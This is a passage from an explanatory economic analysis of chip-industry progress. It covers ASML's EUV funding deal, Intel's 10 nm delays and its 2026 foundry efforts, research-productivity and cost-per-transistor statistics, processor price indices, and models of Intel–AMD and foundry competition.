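Adding these sums together overstates the customers' contribution to research, because under the programme ASML returned all the money from the share sales to its other shareholders. Only the €1.38 billion was for research, and the customers would pay it between 2013 and 2017. At about €276 million a year, this was a large addition for a company that had spent around €600 million on research in 2012. Intel also promised to order machines in advance, which reduced the risk that ASML would develop something nobody bought.

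Only a third of Intel's research money was for EUV. The other €553 million was for machines to handle wafers 450 millimetres across, which have 2.25 times the area of the standard 300-millimetre wafer. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief operating officer, said that larger wafers could double a factory's capacity for a fraction of the cost. The industry later abandoned the larger wafers. In 2012 Intel seems to have cared more about cheaper production at very high volume than about finer printing.

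ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, said that the results of the research Intel was paying for would be available to every chip maker "with no restrictions", so TSMC and Samsung could use them to compete with Intel. But no single customer bought enough machines to justify developing EUV, so an Intel-only version would have been ruinously expensive or would never have existed.

A hypothetical example shows why large rivals might share such a cost. Suppose the research costs €1.4 billion and getting the machines sooner is worth €600 million to each of three customers. None would pay for it alone. If all three split the cost equally, each pays about €467 million and comes out ahead. If one refuses, the other two would have to pay €700 million each, which is more than getting the machines sooner is worth to them, and the project fails. Each company therefore has a reason to pay even though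 its rivals benefit. With fifty small customers, each could assume its contribution made no difference. The shrinking number of leading-edge firms may have made this kind of cooperation easier.

The shares gave customers another reason to take part, because a customer that owned part of ASML would get back part of any high prices ASML later charged. ASML protected its independence by giving the new shares no votes except in rare circumstances. It also needed clearance from American antitrust authorities, which it had obtained by September (ASML, 2012).

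How much sooner EUV arrived because of the programme is unknown. ASML had aimed for the second half of the decade, and chip makers began volume production with EUV late in that period. The best evidence that the programme helped is ASML's statement that the programme made it easier to buy Cymer, whose light source was holding the machines back. By 2022, EUV was in high-volume production at the 5 nm node (ASML, *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law*, 2022).

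### Why Intel's 10 nm process was late

Intel's 14 nm process reached customers in 2014, and Intel planned to follow it with 10 nm in about 2016. In 2015 it moved the date to the second half of 2017. It shipped a small number of 10 nm chips in 2018 and didn't ship them in volume until 2019. TSMC had been making comparable 7 nm chips since early 2018.

The best-supported explanation is that Intel tried to do too much at once. A new node usually doubled density, but Intel aimed for 2.7 times the density of 14 nm, partly to make up for the growing time between nodes. It introduced new materials for some of the wiring and a new way of placing electrical contacts on top of transistors. Its finest wire spacing was 36 nanometres, which required quadruple patterning. TSMC chose 40, about the limit of what two rounds of patterning with 193-nanometre light can achieve. In April 2018 Krzanich, by then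 chief executive, told investors that some features took four, five or six patterning steps and that this was hurting yields. American memory makers had lost the 64K generation to Japan around 1980 in much the same way.

EUV would have removed many of these steps, but the lack of it doesn't fully explain Intel's delay, because TSMC's first 7 nm process did not use EUV either. Samsung began making 7 nm chips with EUV in late 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019 with a revised version of its process. Intel had reserved EUV for the node after 10 nm, so every delay to 10 nm pushed EUV back as well. Intel then ran into defects on that node too, and its first EUV chips did not go on sale until late 2023, which prolonged its problems.

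Another common explanation is that Intel lost out on volume. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive until 2013, told *The Atlantic* that year that Intel had turned down the chance to make the iPhone's processor because Apple's price was below Intel's forecast cost. He said the forecast was wrong and the volume was a hundred times what anyone had expected. By 2018 the world was buying about 1.4 billion smartphones a year and about 260 million PCs. A company that makes more chips can also learn faster. Bown and Wang cite work by the economists Irwin and Klenow, who found that the unit cost of making memory chips fell 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubled.

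Intel's missing out on the phone business helps explain how TSMC could afford to catch up, but it is a weaker explanation for why Intel stumbled, because the timing does not fit very well. Intel's revenue reached a record in 2018, and its 14 nm fabs could not keep up with orders. Intel had enough customers to pay for 10 nm but could not make the process work.

Critics also blame shareholder pressure, and can point to the more than $35 billion Intel spent on share buybacks from 2018 to 2020. Those buybacks came after the important decisions about 10 nm, although Intel had also made large ones in 2011 and 2014. Its research budget did not shrink in the years when the process went wrong. In 2015 Intel spent about $12 billion on research and development and TSMC about $2 billion, though Intel's figure included designing its own chips. Pressure for profit could have done damage that wouldn't appear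 in the budget, for example by making managers slow to report bad news or reluctant to buy EUV machines early, but this remains a guess without internal records from the period.

TSMC's success does not prove that the foundry model caused its lead. GlobalFoundries and UMC, an older Taiwanese chip maker, were also foundries without competing products, but both left the leading edge, while Samsung stayed there despite competing with some of its customers. TSMC had far more volume than the other foundries, but it won some of that volume by delivering on time, so volume was both a cause and an effect of its lead.

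The histories of three companies famous for their outcomes can't show how large any of these effects were, especially since phones, EUV and Intel's mistake all changed the industry within a few years. They are more useful for ruling out simple explanations. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, so a lack of EUV machines can't fully explain Intel's delay. Intel's research budget also makes it unlikely that the company simply spent too little. The cases do lend credibility to the limited claim that commercial demand determined who could afford the next node but didn't ensure that they would reach it on time, since Intel had both the money and the motive and was still about three years late.

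### Intel at the end of 2026

Intel has since tried to win the outside customers it once did without. In 2021 it set out to become a major foundry, and it now hopes to compete for TSMC's customers with its 18A process and the planned 14A. But its old problem of taking too large a step has recurred. In June 2026 its finance chief, David Zinsner, said this was partly why 18A had been late, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍* (2026).

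Intel's technology does seem to be recovering. Intel (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that it was using High-NA EUV in volume production of some laptop processors. High-NA machines are ASML's next generation of EUV equipment, with a numerical aperture of 0.55, and Intel is adopting them early after adopting the previous generation late. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* reports that Zinsner has also said 14A's defect density is falling at a rate Intel had not seen since 22 nm.

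Customers have been slower to arrive. On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first external customer for 18A without naming it. The customer has chosen 18A-P, an improved version. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and that Intel did not explain how the two cases differ. Tan also put the yield of 18A at 70 per cent. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) notes that he did not specify the measure, and 70 per cent would be a much better result for a large server chip than for a small one. Microsoft will use Intel's packaging technology for chips of its own design, a smaller commitment than having Intel make the chips.

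Intel is still far from pooling other companies' demand. Its foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 58 per cent in a year. But Blackwood (2026) reports in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* that Intel subtracted $6.3 billion for sales between its own divisions, so outside customers probably brought in around half a billion dollars. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that the foundry lost $1.9 billion in the quarter. Intel also raised $23 billion from investors for its recovery by selling new shares.

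In 2025, Manufacturing Dive quoted Tan as saying that Intel would add capacity only when it had "committed external demand". A company that expects its next fab to stand half empty has good reason to be cautious, but fabs take years to build, and demand can change faster. In June 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity. By the third quarter, AI had helped raise Intel's data-centre revenue by 78 per cent from a year earlier, and Tan's immediate priority was to make more server processors.

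## Industry statistics: what it has cost to keep chips improving

From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, chip companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a processor about every two years. Each doubling took more research than the one before, and the later ones probably saved buyers less money. Industry-wide statistics show roughly how large both changes were, but are much less useful for working out what caused them.

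### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth in transistor counts with the research behind it. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort, so that

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

To measure effort, they added up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment from around the world. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. Suppose a company spends $10 million when a graduate earns $10,000, and $1 billion when a graduate earns $100,000. Its spending has risen 100-fold, but its effort has risen only tenfold, from 1,000 people to 10,000. Without this correction,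 a general rise in pay would make research seem to become less productive.

By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a steady 35 per cent a year (continuously compounded, which equals 41 per cent from one year to the next, or a doubling every two years). If growth was steady, research productivity fell 18-fold over the period, or 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it about every ten years.

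The steady 35 per cent growth rate is a trend line rather than a separate measurement for each year. If growth had already slowed by 2014, as chip architects report, research productivity fell by more than 18-fold. The 1971 research total is a greater worry, because undercounting early research would exaggerate the rise in research effort. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they included companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Their figures also cover only companies, so if university and government laboratories did a larger share of the work in 1971 than in 2014, total effort rose by less than 18-fold.

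The result also depends on how much of each company's research is counted. IBM, Toshiba and Samsung make many things besides chips, so the main estimate uses the share of their patents that concern semiconductors to estimate their spending on semiconductor research. Applying the same discount to every company, including specialists such as Intel, reduces the rise to 8-fold. Keeping the broad measure but halving the weight of the conglomerates and some newer firms, mainly memory makers, raises it to 26-fold.

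For Intel alone the figure is 347, mostly because Intel started so small. In 1971 it was three years old and accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending. A company whose share rises from 0.4 to 8 per cent while the industry's total grows 18-fold increases its own spending 360-fold. Early Intel also built on work that others had paid for. For instance, it began selling DRAM chips in 1970, but Robert Dennard had invented that type of memory at IBM. Dividing the whole industry's progress by Intel's small budget therefore overstates how productive the young company was. Bloom and colleagues had already adjusted for Intel's later move into other kinds of research, so that move does not explain the figure. They scaled down Intel's research in line with the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, which fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010.

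Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that even the industry-wide result is fragile. They start from the 8-fold estimate and suppose that half of the semiconductor research had nothing to do with packing in more transistors, that the loss of talented people to software left the average researcher a quarter as productive as before, and that ageing companies became half as efficient. On those assumptions, doublings became twice as easy. The estimate therefore depends heavily on things nobody has measured, though they think it very unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The assumptions about talent and ageing companies would change the explanation for the rising cost more than the cost itself, because a company with weaker recruits or slower managers still has to pay more for each doubling.

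### What would happen if effort stopped rising

The economist Brad DeLong objected to treating constant exponential growth as normal. In *Must-Read* (2017), he responded to an early draft that estimated a 25-fold rise in research effort. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its original level. He considered going from 32 million to 64 million times that level a vastly bigger step than going from one to two, and thought it odd to be surprised that it took 25 times as many researchers.

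Guzey and colleagues quantify a similar objection, that measured research productivity depends on how an idea is assumed to contribute. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each adds a fixed percentage.

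Both descriptions fit the same data, as an equation that Bloom and colleagues use makes clear:

growth rate = constant × effort × density<sup>−β</sup>.

The exponent β measures how quickly progress becomes harder. It is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in density, which is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.19. Percentage growth per researcher is therefore proportional to density to the power of −0.19. The number of transistors gained is that percentage times the density, so transistors gained per researcher rise with density to the power of 0.81. DeLong has a good objection to the claim that ideas in general are harder to find, but it does not change what companies had to spend to keep Moore's law going, because the law is about doublings. In their reply to Guzey and colleagues, the economists accepted that ideas have no natural unit and based their argument on exponential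 growth.

The equation also gives an idea of what would happen if companies stopped increasing their research. After one more doubling of density, growth would fall to 35% × 2<sup>−0.19</sup>, or about 31 per cent a year. After five doublings it would be 35% × 32<sup>−0.19</sup>, or 18 per cent. The doublings would also take longer and longer to arrive:

| Doublings since effort stopped rising | Growth in density per year | Years taken with effort frozen | Years taken with effort still rising |
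|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 27% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 18% | 14 | 10 |
| 10 | 9% | 41 | 20 |

The equation implies that if companies had held research at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown about 1,200-fold by 2014. They actually grew about 3 million-fold. The shortfall would have been barely noticeable for the first few years.

These figures assume that growth is proportional to research effort, so that twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. In reality, some of them would duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues also tried a version in which growth is proportional to effort raised to the power of three-quarters. An 18-fold rise in spending then counts as about a ninefold rise in useful effort, so research productivity falls by a factor of about nine rather than 18. The equation also assumes that research caused the growth,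 which the data cannot establish because both rose throughout the period.

Compared with other fields, chips have been easy to improve. With β at 0.19, the effort needed to keep up the pace rises by about 14 per cent with each doubling of density. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4, so the effort needed rises more than tenfold with each doubling of productivity. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies expanded their research so much. They suggest that companies may have done this because chips are useful almost everywhere, so demand grew fast enough to make the extra research worth paying for. If so, commercial demand was the main force behind sixty years of progress, but they do not test this interpretation.

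### How much cheaper each transistor became

Companies could justify this research partly because each new node made transistors cheaper to manufacture. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, splits the cost into two parts:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of working silicon × area per transistor.

A new node typically halved the area of each transistor. The cost of processing a given area rose only slowly over the long run, because manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers that were cheaper per unit of area. If the cost of a transistor halves every three years, the usual gap between nodes until the mid-1990s, it falls by 21 per cent a year; if it halves every two years, it falls by 29 per cent a year. Flamm therefore estimates that manufacturing cost per transistor fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year while this pattern lasted.

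Wafers have not grown since the industry adopted the 300-millimetre size in about 2002. Intel helped ASML prepare for 450-millimetre wafers, but chipmakers never moved to them. According to figures that Intel gave investors in 2015, processing a given area of silicon cost 2.5 times as much at 14 nm as at 130 nm. Each transistor still cost roughly 90 per cent less, because the area per transistor had shrunk by about 96 per cent.

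Intel's figures are hard to rely on, because it had told investors a different story three years earlier. Flamm digitised the charts from both presentations and calculated how fast the cost per transistor fell in the run-up to each node:

| Node | First Intel product | Yearly fall, from Intel's 2012 chart | Yearly fall, from Intel's 2015 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 32% | 12% |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 30% | 16% |
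| 45 nm | 2007 | 28% | 18% |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 18% | 14% |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 18% | 13% |
| 14 nm | 2014 | – | 19% |

In the first version, progress slows sharply after 45 nm. In the second, the early gains are much smaller and the fastest fall comes at the end. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from counting the transistors on real chips to a theoretical measure of density that ignores the extra space wiring takes up. Delays to new nodes also slow the annual fall in costs. Intel's 2015 forecast for 10 nm implied that costs would fall by 21 per cent a year if the node arrived in 2017. The chips shipped in volume in late 2019, and spreading the same saving over the longer period cuts the rate to under 10 per cent a year.

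By about 2012, several companies that bought their chips from foundries were complaining that transistors cost more at the 20 nm node than at the previous one. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm for five years. Production volume was part of the reason their experience differed from Intel's. Flamm cites estimates of $10 million to $18 million for a set of photomasks at 14 nm, up from at most $700,000 at 130 nm. A $14 million set adds $2,800 to the cost of each wafer if the designer needs 5,000 wafers, but only $28 if it needs 500,000. The same node could therefore lower the cost of a transistor for Intel while raising it for a small customer.

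### The dispute over processor prices

Chip prices depend on the seller's margin as well as its costs. Economists have disagreed for years about whether the rapid fall in the price of computing power in Intel's desktop processors ended. The official American price index suggests that it did. Bloomberg View's *Breaking Moore's Law?* (2015) reports that the index fell by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013.

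The official method compares the price of the same model at different dates. Suppose a chip that performs 100 tasks a second costs $200. A year later, its maker launches one that performs 200 tasks a second, also for $200, and keeps the old chip's list price at $200. Neither chip's price has changed, so the index shows no fall, yet someone buying the new chip pays half as much for each task per second. The method used to work because Intel cut the prices of old chips whenever it launched better ones, but Intel largely stopped doing this after 2006.

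A hedonic price index tries to solve the problem by putting a price on each feature. The economist collects the prices and specifications of many chips in two periods and fits an equation such as

log(price) = *a* + *b* × log(speed) + *c* × log(cores) + *d* × (1 if the later period, otherwise 0).

The coefficients *b* and *c* estimate how much more buyers pay for a faster chip or one with more cores. *d* is the change in price between the periods for a chip of unchanged quality. If *d* is −0.22, prices have fallen by about 20 per cent.

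David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel built such an index using chips' scores on standard performance tests. It fell by 22 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013 when they used the prices of all models. But they suspected that Intel was giving large customers secret discounts on older chips, which would make the list prices misleading. When they used only prices from soon after each chip's launch, the index fell by 43 per cent a year. In the final version of their study, which Flamm discusses, it fell by 42 per cent a year in both 2000–04 and 2009–13.

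Flamm's own hedonic index includes many more features, such as the chip's basic design, built-in memory and power consumption. It fell by about 50 per cent a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, but by only 3.5 per cent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

He argues that test scores alone are not enough, because features also affect what a chip costs to make. He simulated a market in which the true price of a chip of constant quality fell by $10. An equation that included every relevant feature correctly estimated the fall at $10, but one that used speed alone estimated it at $75. The most direct evidence on Intel comes from a 2017 study by Sawyer and So, which he cites. They used only early prices, as Byrne and colleagues had done, and found the same rapid fall. When they added the chips' other features, most of the fall disappeared. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from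 the choice of features than from the choice of prices.

Intel may still have given hidden discounts. Flamm looked for them by comparing Intel's list prices with what online retailers charged for 163 processors, and found no change in the relationship after 2006. But his retail data stop in 2010, just before the years when the two indexes differ most, and do not cover what large computer makers paid.

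The performance tests also make a fall of 43 per cent a year hard to accept at face value, because it would mean that computing power per dollar rose by 75 per cent a year. Flamm finds that the scores of Intel's desktop processors rose by only 17 to 25 per cent a year between 2005 and 2016. From about 2010, Intel was also trying to raise its average selling price. A hedonic index can produce the larger figure if the fastest chips sell at a steep premium, because it then values every gain in speed at that premium.

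Price declines also appear to have slowed for other products. Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38 per cent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose slightly over the next five years. Quality-adjusted prices for foundry wafers were falling by 16 per cent a year in 2005 and 8 per cent in 2010. On balance Flamm has the better case that price declines slowed, though their exact size is uncertain. It is less clear how much of the slowdown was technical, because competition may also have weakened. By 2011 three companies sold most of the world's DRAM and AMD had become a much weaker rival to Intel, so sellers may have kept more of each saving. None of these series covers AI accelerators, whose price-performance has followed a different trend.

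### Wright's law and the role of demand

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying aircraft production, proposed that costs fall with experience. Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

cost = *a* × (cumulative output)<sup>−*w*</sup>.

Every doubling of cumulative output then cuts the cost by the same percentage. If *w* is 0.32, the cut is 20 per cent, the figure that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. The usual explanation is learning by doing, meaning that manufacturers find better methods as they produce more. Moore's law, in the general form that economists apply to any technology, makes cost depend on the date alone:

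cost = *a* × e<sup>−*mt*</sup>,

where *t* is time in years and *m* is the rate of decline.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, ranging from beer and aluminium to transistors and solar panels. They fitted each formula to the data available by some past year and compared its predictions with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast for a technology was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

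The economist Devendra Sahal had explained why this might happen. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate *g*, it equals e<sup>*gt*</sup> times its starting value. Putting this into Wright's formula gives a cost that falls in proportion to e<sup>−*wgt*</sup>, which is Moore's law with *m* equal to *w* × *g*. For example, if cumulative output doubles every year and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by 20 per cent a year. It is then impossible to tell from the figures whether experience or the passage of time was responsible. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of their technologies. They also tried a formula that included both time and cumulative output, which fitted past data well but forecast badly, as expected when two explanations are so hard to separate.

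The difference matters as soon as output stops growing steadily. Suppose a manufacturer has made 1,000 units in all, half of them in the past year, and its yearly output then stays at 500:

| Years after output levels off | Cumulative output | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $0.80 | $0.64 |
| 6 | 4,000 | $0.64 | $0.26 |
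| 14 | 8,000 | $0.51 | $0.04 |

Under Wright's law, costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production, so a boom in orders speeds up progress and a slump slows it. Under Moore's law, costs fall on a fixed schedule regardless of demand, so a company's commercial motives affect who profits from progress but not how fast it happens.

The slight advantage of Wright's law in forecasting is weak evidence that demand matters. People buy more chips when chips get cheaper, which would produce the same pattern even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. Research effort may also explain the pattern, since it rose along with chip output for more than forty years. Separating these explanations requires cases in which demand or research changed abruptly, but Nagy and colleagues had very few technologies whose yearly output ever fell by much.

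## Economic models: whether competition speeds up chip progress

Economists use models to estimate how fast chips would have improved with more or fewer companies, which industry statistics cannot show. They model the decisions of chip makers and their customers, then simulate a market with different firms or policies. In a model of Intel and AMD, competition made processors much cheaper but slightly slowed their improvement. Another model covers the foundries.

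### Two theories of rivalry and innovation

In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that companies with market power innovate more, because the prospect of monopoly profit makes research worth funding. Kenneth Arrow, however, argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate, because profit from a better product would partly replace the profit it already earns from its existing one.

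Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its present chip and would earn $12 billion from a better one, so developing the better chip gains it only $2 billion a year. A newcomer with the same better chip might take enough of the market to earn $6 billion, so it has a stronger reason to do the research. But if two companies launch similar chips and start a price war, each might earn only $500 million, and neither would have paid for the research if it had expected this.

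Later economists combined these arguments. In a 2005 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, competition makes evenly matched firms try harder to get ahead, but it also reduces what a lagging firm can earn by catching up. Innovation is therefore fastest at a moderate level of competition.

Computer chips last for years, so someone who owns a working processor needs a reason to buy another. Even a company with no rivals therefore has to compete with the chips it has already sold. In 2004, 82 per cent of PC purchases were replacements.

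### Building a market without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied PC processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD together had about 95 per cent of sales. Because the data contain no period without AMD, Goettler and Gordon used a structural model, which represents the choices that produced the data and can be solved again under different conditions.

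In the model, a buyer's benefit from a new chip is

*γ* × quality − *α* × price + brand preference + personal taste.

The buyer compares this with keeping the old chip, knowing that later chips will probably be better. Each quarter, Intel and AMD choose a price and a research budget. Research either fails or raises quality by one step of 20 per cent, and the chance of success is

*a* × research spending ÷ (1 + *a* × research spending).

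For Intel, *a* is about 0.001 when spending is in millions of dollars. A budget of $1 billion a quarter gives a 50 per cent chance of success, and doubling it raises the chance to only 67 per cent. A company that is behind has a higher *a* because it can learn from the leader's work, a benefit economists call a spillover.

To estimate the model, Goettler and Gordon tried different values for its seven main unknowns. For each set of values, they computed how companies and buyers would behave if they all anticipated one another's choices, then simulated the 48 quarters thousands of times. They chose the set whose simulations came closest to matching 15 facts about the real market, such as average prices, the rate of improvement and research as a share of revenue.

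The estimates imply that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel chip than for an equally good AMD one. They also imply that AMD got nearly twice as much as Intel from each research dollar. In the model, this accounts for AMD's occasional lead on a much smaller budget. The model's fit is reasonable but not close everywhere. Simulated prices average $206 for Intel and $123 for AMD, compared with actual averages of $220 and $100, and the model fails a formal statistical test.

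Goettler and Gordon then kept the estimates, removed AMD and solved the model again. They also simulated competition between two companies identical to Intel, and a planner who sets prices and research to maximise the combined benefit to buyers and companies. The last column of the table converts the simulated rate of improvement into a doubling time.

| Market | Average price | Research per quarter | Quality steps per quarter | Time for quality to double |
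|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $194 | $830 million | 0.599 | 19.0 months |
| Intel alone | $297 | $1,672 million | 0.624 | 18.3 months |
| Two identical Intels | $147 | $652 million | 0.501 | 22.8 months |
| Planner | $44 | $6,672 million | 0.869 | 13.1 months |

Without AMD, quality would have improved 4.2 per cent faster. Over ten years, that amounts to one extra step in quality, which would have made the best chip about 20 per cent better. Intel would have spent twice as much on research as the two companies did together. Prices would have been about 50 per cent higher, leaving consumers $12 billion a year worse off even after counting the benefit of better chips.

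### Why a monopolist would keep innovating

Suppose the owners of old chips would pay $200 for a new one that is twice as fast and costs $50 to make. A monopolist can charge nearly $200 and keep about $150. If a rival sells almost the same chip, the price might fall to $100, leaving each company $50 per sale and fewer sales. With or without a rival, a company must improve its chips to persuade owners to upgrade, but a monopolist earns more from each improvement.

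A monopolist also risks less by keeping its price high, because customers who put off buying will probably buy from it later. If Intel keeps its price high while competing with AMD, customers who delay may choose AMD when they do buy.

Without AMD, high prices would have made people wait longer to upgrade. In the simulation, the average upgrade brought a chip 261 per cent better than the old one with AMD in the market, and 410 per cent better without it. The best chip on sale would have improved slightly faster without AMD, but people would have been using older chips, so the computing power in use could have been lower.

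The same model suggests that shutting AMD out of part of the market could speed up innovation and benefit consumers, which is an uncomfortable result for antitrust policy. AMD accused Intel of rewarding PC makers for using only Intel chips, and in 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, innovation was fastest when AMD was excluded from half the market, at 4.8 per cent above the level with no exclusion. Consumers did best when AMD was excluded from 40 per cent. These gains are small for a model that misses AMD's average price by more than a fifth, so they are a weak defence of Intel's alleged conduct.

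### When competition would speed up progress

The result depends on the market. If many people are buying their first computer, a monopolist can sell to them without improving on its old chips, so it has less reason to innovate. With enough first-time buyers, two companies improve quality faster than one. Two companies also improve quality faster if buyers care much more about quality and less about price than Goettler and Gordon estimate for PC processors.

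The effect of competition also depends on spillovers, or how easily companies learn from each other. At the estimated level of spillovers, a lead doesn't last long, so companies have less reason to pursue one. With spillovers at 40 per cent of that level, two identical companies innovate 11.2 per cent faster than a monopolist. With no spillovers, one company eventually falls so far behind that it stops trying to innovate. The leader then slows down, and quality rises by only 0.438 steps a quarter. The weak rival still limits the leader's prices, which reduces the leader's reward for innovating, but it no longer threatens to overtake the leader.

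The finding also depends on companies planning ahead. If they ignore how current sales reduce future demand, innovation is slightly faster with AMD in the market than under a monopoly. Intel probably thought about future upgrades, but it is hard to verify how fully it allowed for them.

The model also simplifies the industry by assuming that each company sells one product at a time and that no company enters or leaves the market. It assumes that the rivalry between Intel and AMD does not affect progress by equipment suppliers, so it cannot show whether that rivalry led to better manufacturing machines.

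AMD became a much weaker rival after the mid-2000s, which allows a rough check of the model. In the model, this should have changed Intel's pace only modestly. Processor performance had doubled about every 21 months between 1993 and 2004. From 2005 to 2016, by Flamm's figures, Intel's desktop chips took 3 to 4.5 years to double in performance. The model might underestimate the value of a strong rival, or Intel might have resembled the leader whose only competitor had given up. But Dennard scaling broke down at the same time, which would have slowed Intel whatever AMD did.

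### Why so few foundries remain

Foundries face a different problem, because a new process node requires a new fab as well as research. In *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, Miao (2024) examined their progress using quarterly data from the early 2000s to 2023. More than 90 per cent of upgrades moved a foundry forward by a single node. Most of the upgrades that skipped a node involved older technology, and those nearer the frontier, at UMC and the Chinese foundry SMIC, involved very little production.

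Prices for a new node fall quickly after its launch, but the cost of building capacity for it hardly changes. Suppose a wafer sells for $15,000 in the first year and $9,000 two years later, while the fab costs $8,000 per wafer in either case. The leader initially has $7,000 per wafer left for research and other costs, while a company arriving two years later has $1,000. Of the four largest specialist foundries, only TSMC consistently made an operating profit.

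Miao's structural model covers TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC. In each quarter at most one of them, picked at random, decides how much to spend on reaching its next node. If it chooses the most profitable level of research, its chance of success works out as

1 − √(unit cost of research ÷ value of success),

or zero if the unit cost exceeds the value. The value of success is the increase in the company's expected future profits. Miao estimates that a follower pays 22 per cent of the leader's unit cost for research on the same node. Taking the leader's cost as 1, the formula gives these chances:

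| Value of reaching the next node | Leader's chance of success | Follower's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 2 | 29% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Cheaper research helps a follower keep competing, but reaching a node late is worth less. A company several nodes behind must pay for a series of upgrades before it can earn the leader's profits, and if it falls far enough behind, even cheap research isn't worthwhile. The 22 per cent figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 92 per cent. Followers probably have an advantage, but it could be very large or almost negligible.

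The leader keeps developing new nodes because each one gives it a period with few or no competitors, while rivals push down the price of the previous one. It can also keep selling the older nodes. In a simplified version of the model with two companies, both do the most research when their technology is at a similar level, and the one behind stops once the gap is too wide. This explains how an industry can lose most of its companies while the remaining ones keep working on new technology.

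The model may overstate the leader's incentive because it treats the customers for each node as a separate market. But some customers who buy wafers on a new node would otherwise have bought them on the previous one. That brings back Arrow's objection that a successful company's new product partly replaces its own profits.

### What subsidies change in the foundry model

Miao used the model to simulate a permanent American subsidy for building fabs. In the simulation, only TSMC and Samsung compete at the leading edge, and there is some risk of a trade disruption, during which each region can use only chips made in its own fabs. The best subsidy is the one that maximizes the benefit to American consumers minus the subsidy's cost.

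At a 20 per cent risk of disruption, the best subsidy is 16.7 per cent of the investment. It leaves Americans 3.5 per cent better off. Most of that gain comes from extra capacity, which lowers prices and protects supply, and only about 15 per cent comes from faster innovation. The 25 per cent tax credit in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chip making, would be the best rate if the risk were 35 per cent.

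The number of companies also affects capacity. With technology held fixed and a 20 per cent risk, the best subsidy is 9.4 per cent if two companies can make the chips and 19.7 per cent if only one can. A monopolist keeps prices high by building less capacity, so the government has more to correct.

Subsidies do little for a company that is far behind, because it has little chance of catching up even with cheaper fabs. Protection can be more effective. Miao simulated American rules that stop TSMC and Samsung from building fabs in mainland China. At a 20 per cent risk of disruption, the rules more than double what SMIC gains from its next upgrade, because SMIC would have the Chinese market to itself during a disruption. The rules would reduce SMIC's research only if they also made that research more than twice as expensive.

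These figures depend on what the model includes. For example, it leaves out learning by doing, which Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues consider when they analyze subsidies in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024).

### The dispute over concentration

Advocates on both sides of the debate over American competition policy have drawn strong conclusions from the chip industry. *Reshoring and Restoring* (Achilles, Peinert and Rangel, 2024), a report from the American Economic Liberties Project, blames consolidation for shortages, high prices and weak innovation. The project campaigns against concentrated economic power, and Achilles previously worked for Hewlett-Packard, HTC and T-Mobile, which buy chips or products containing them.

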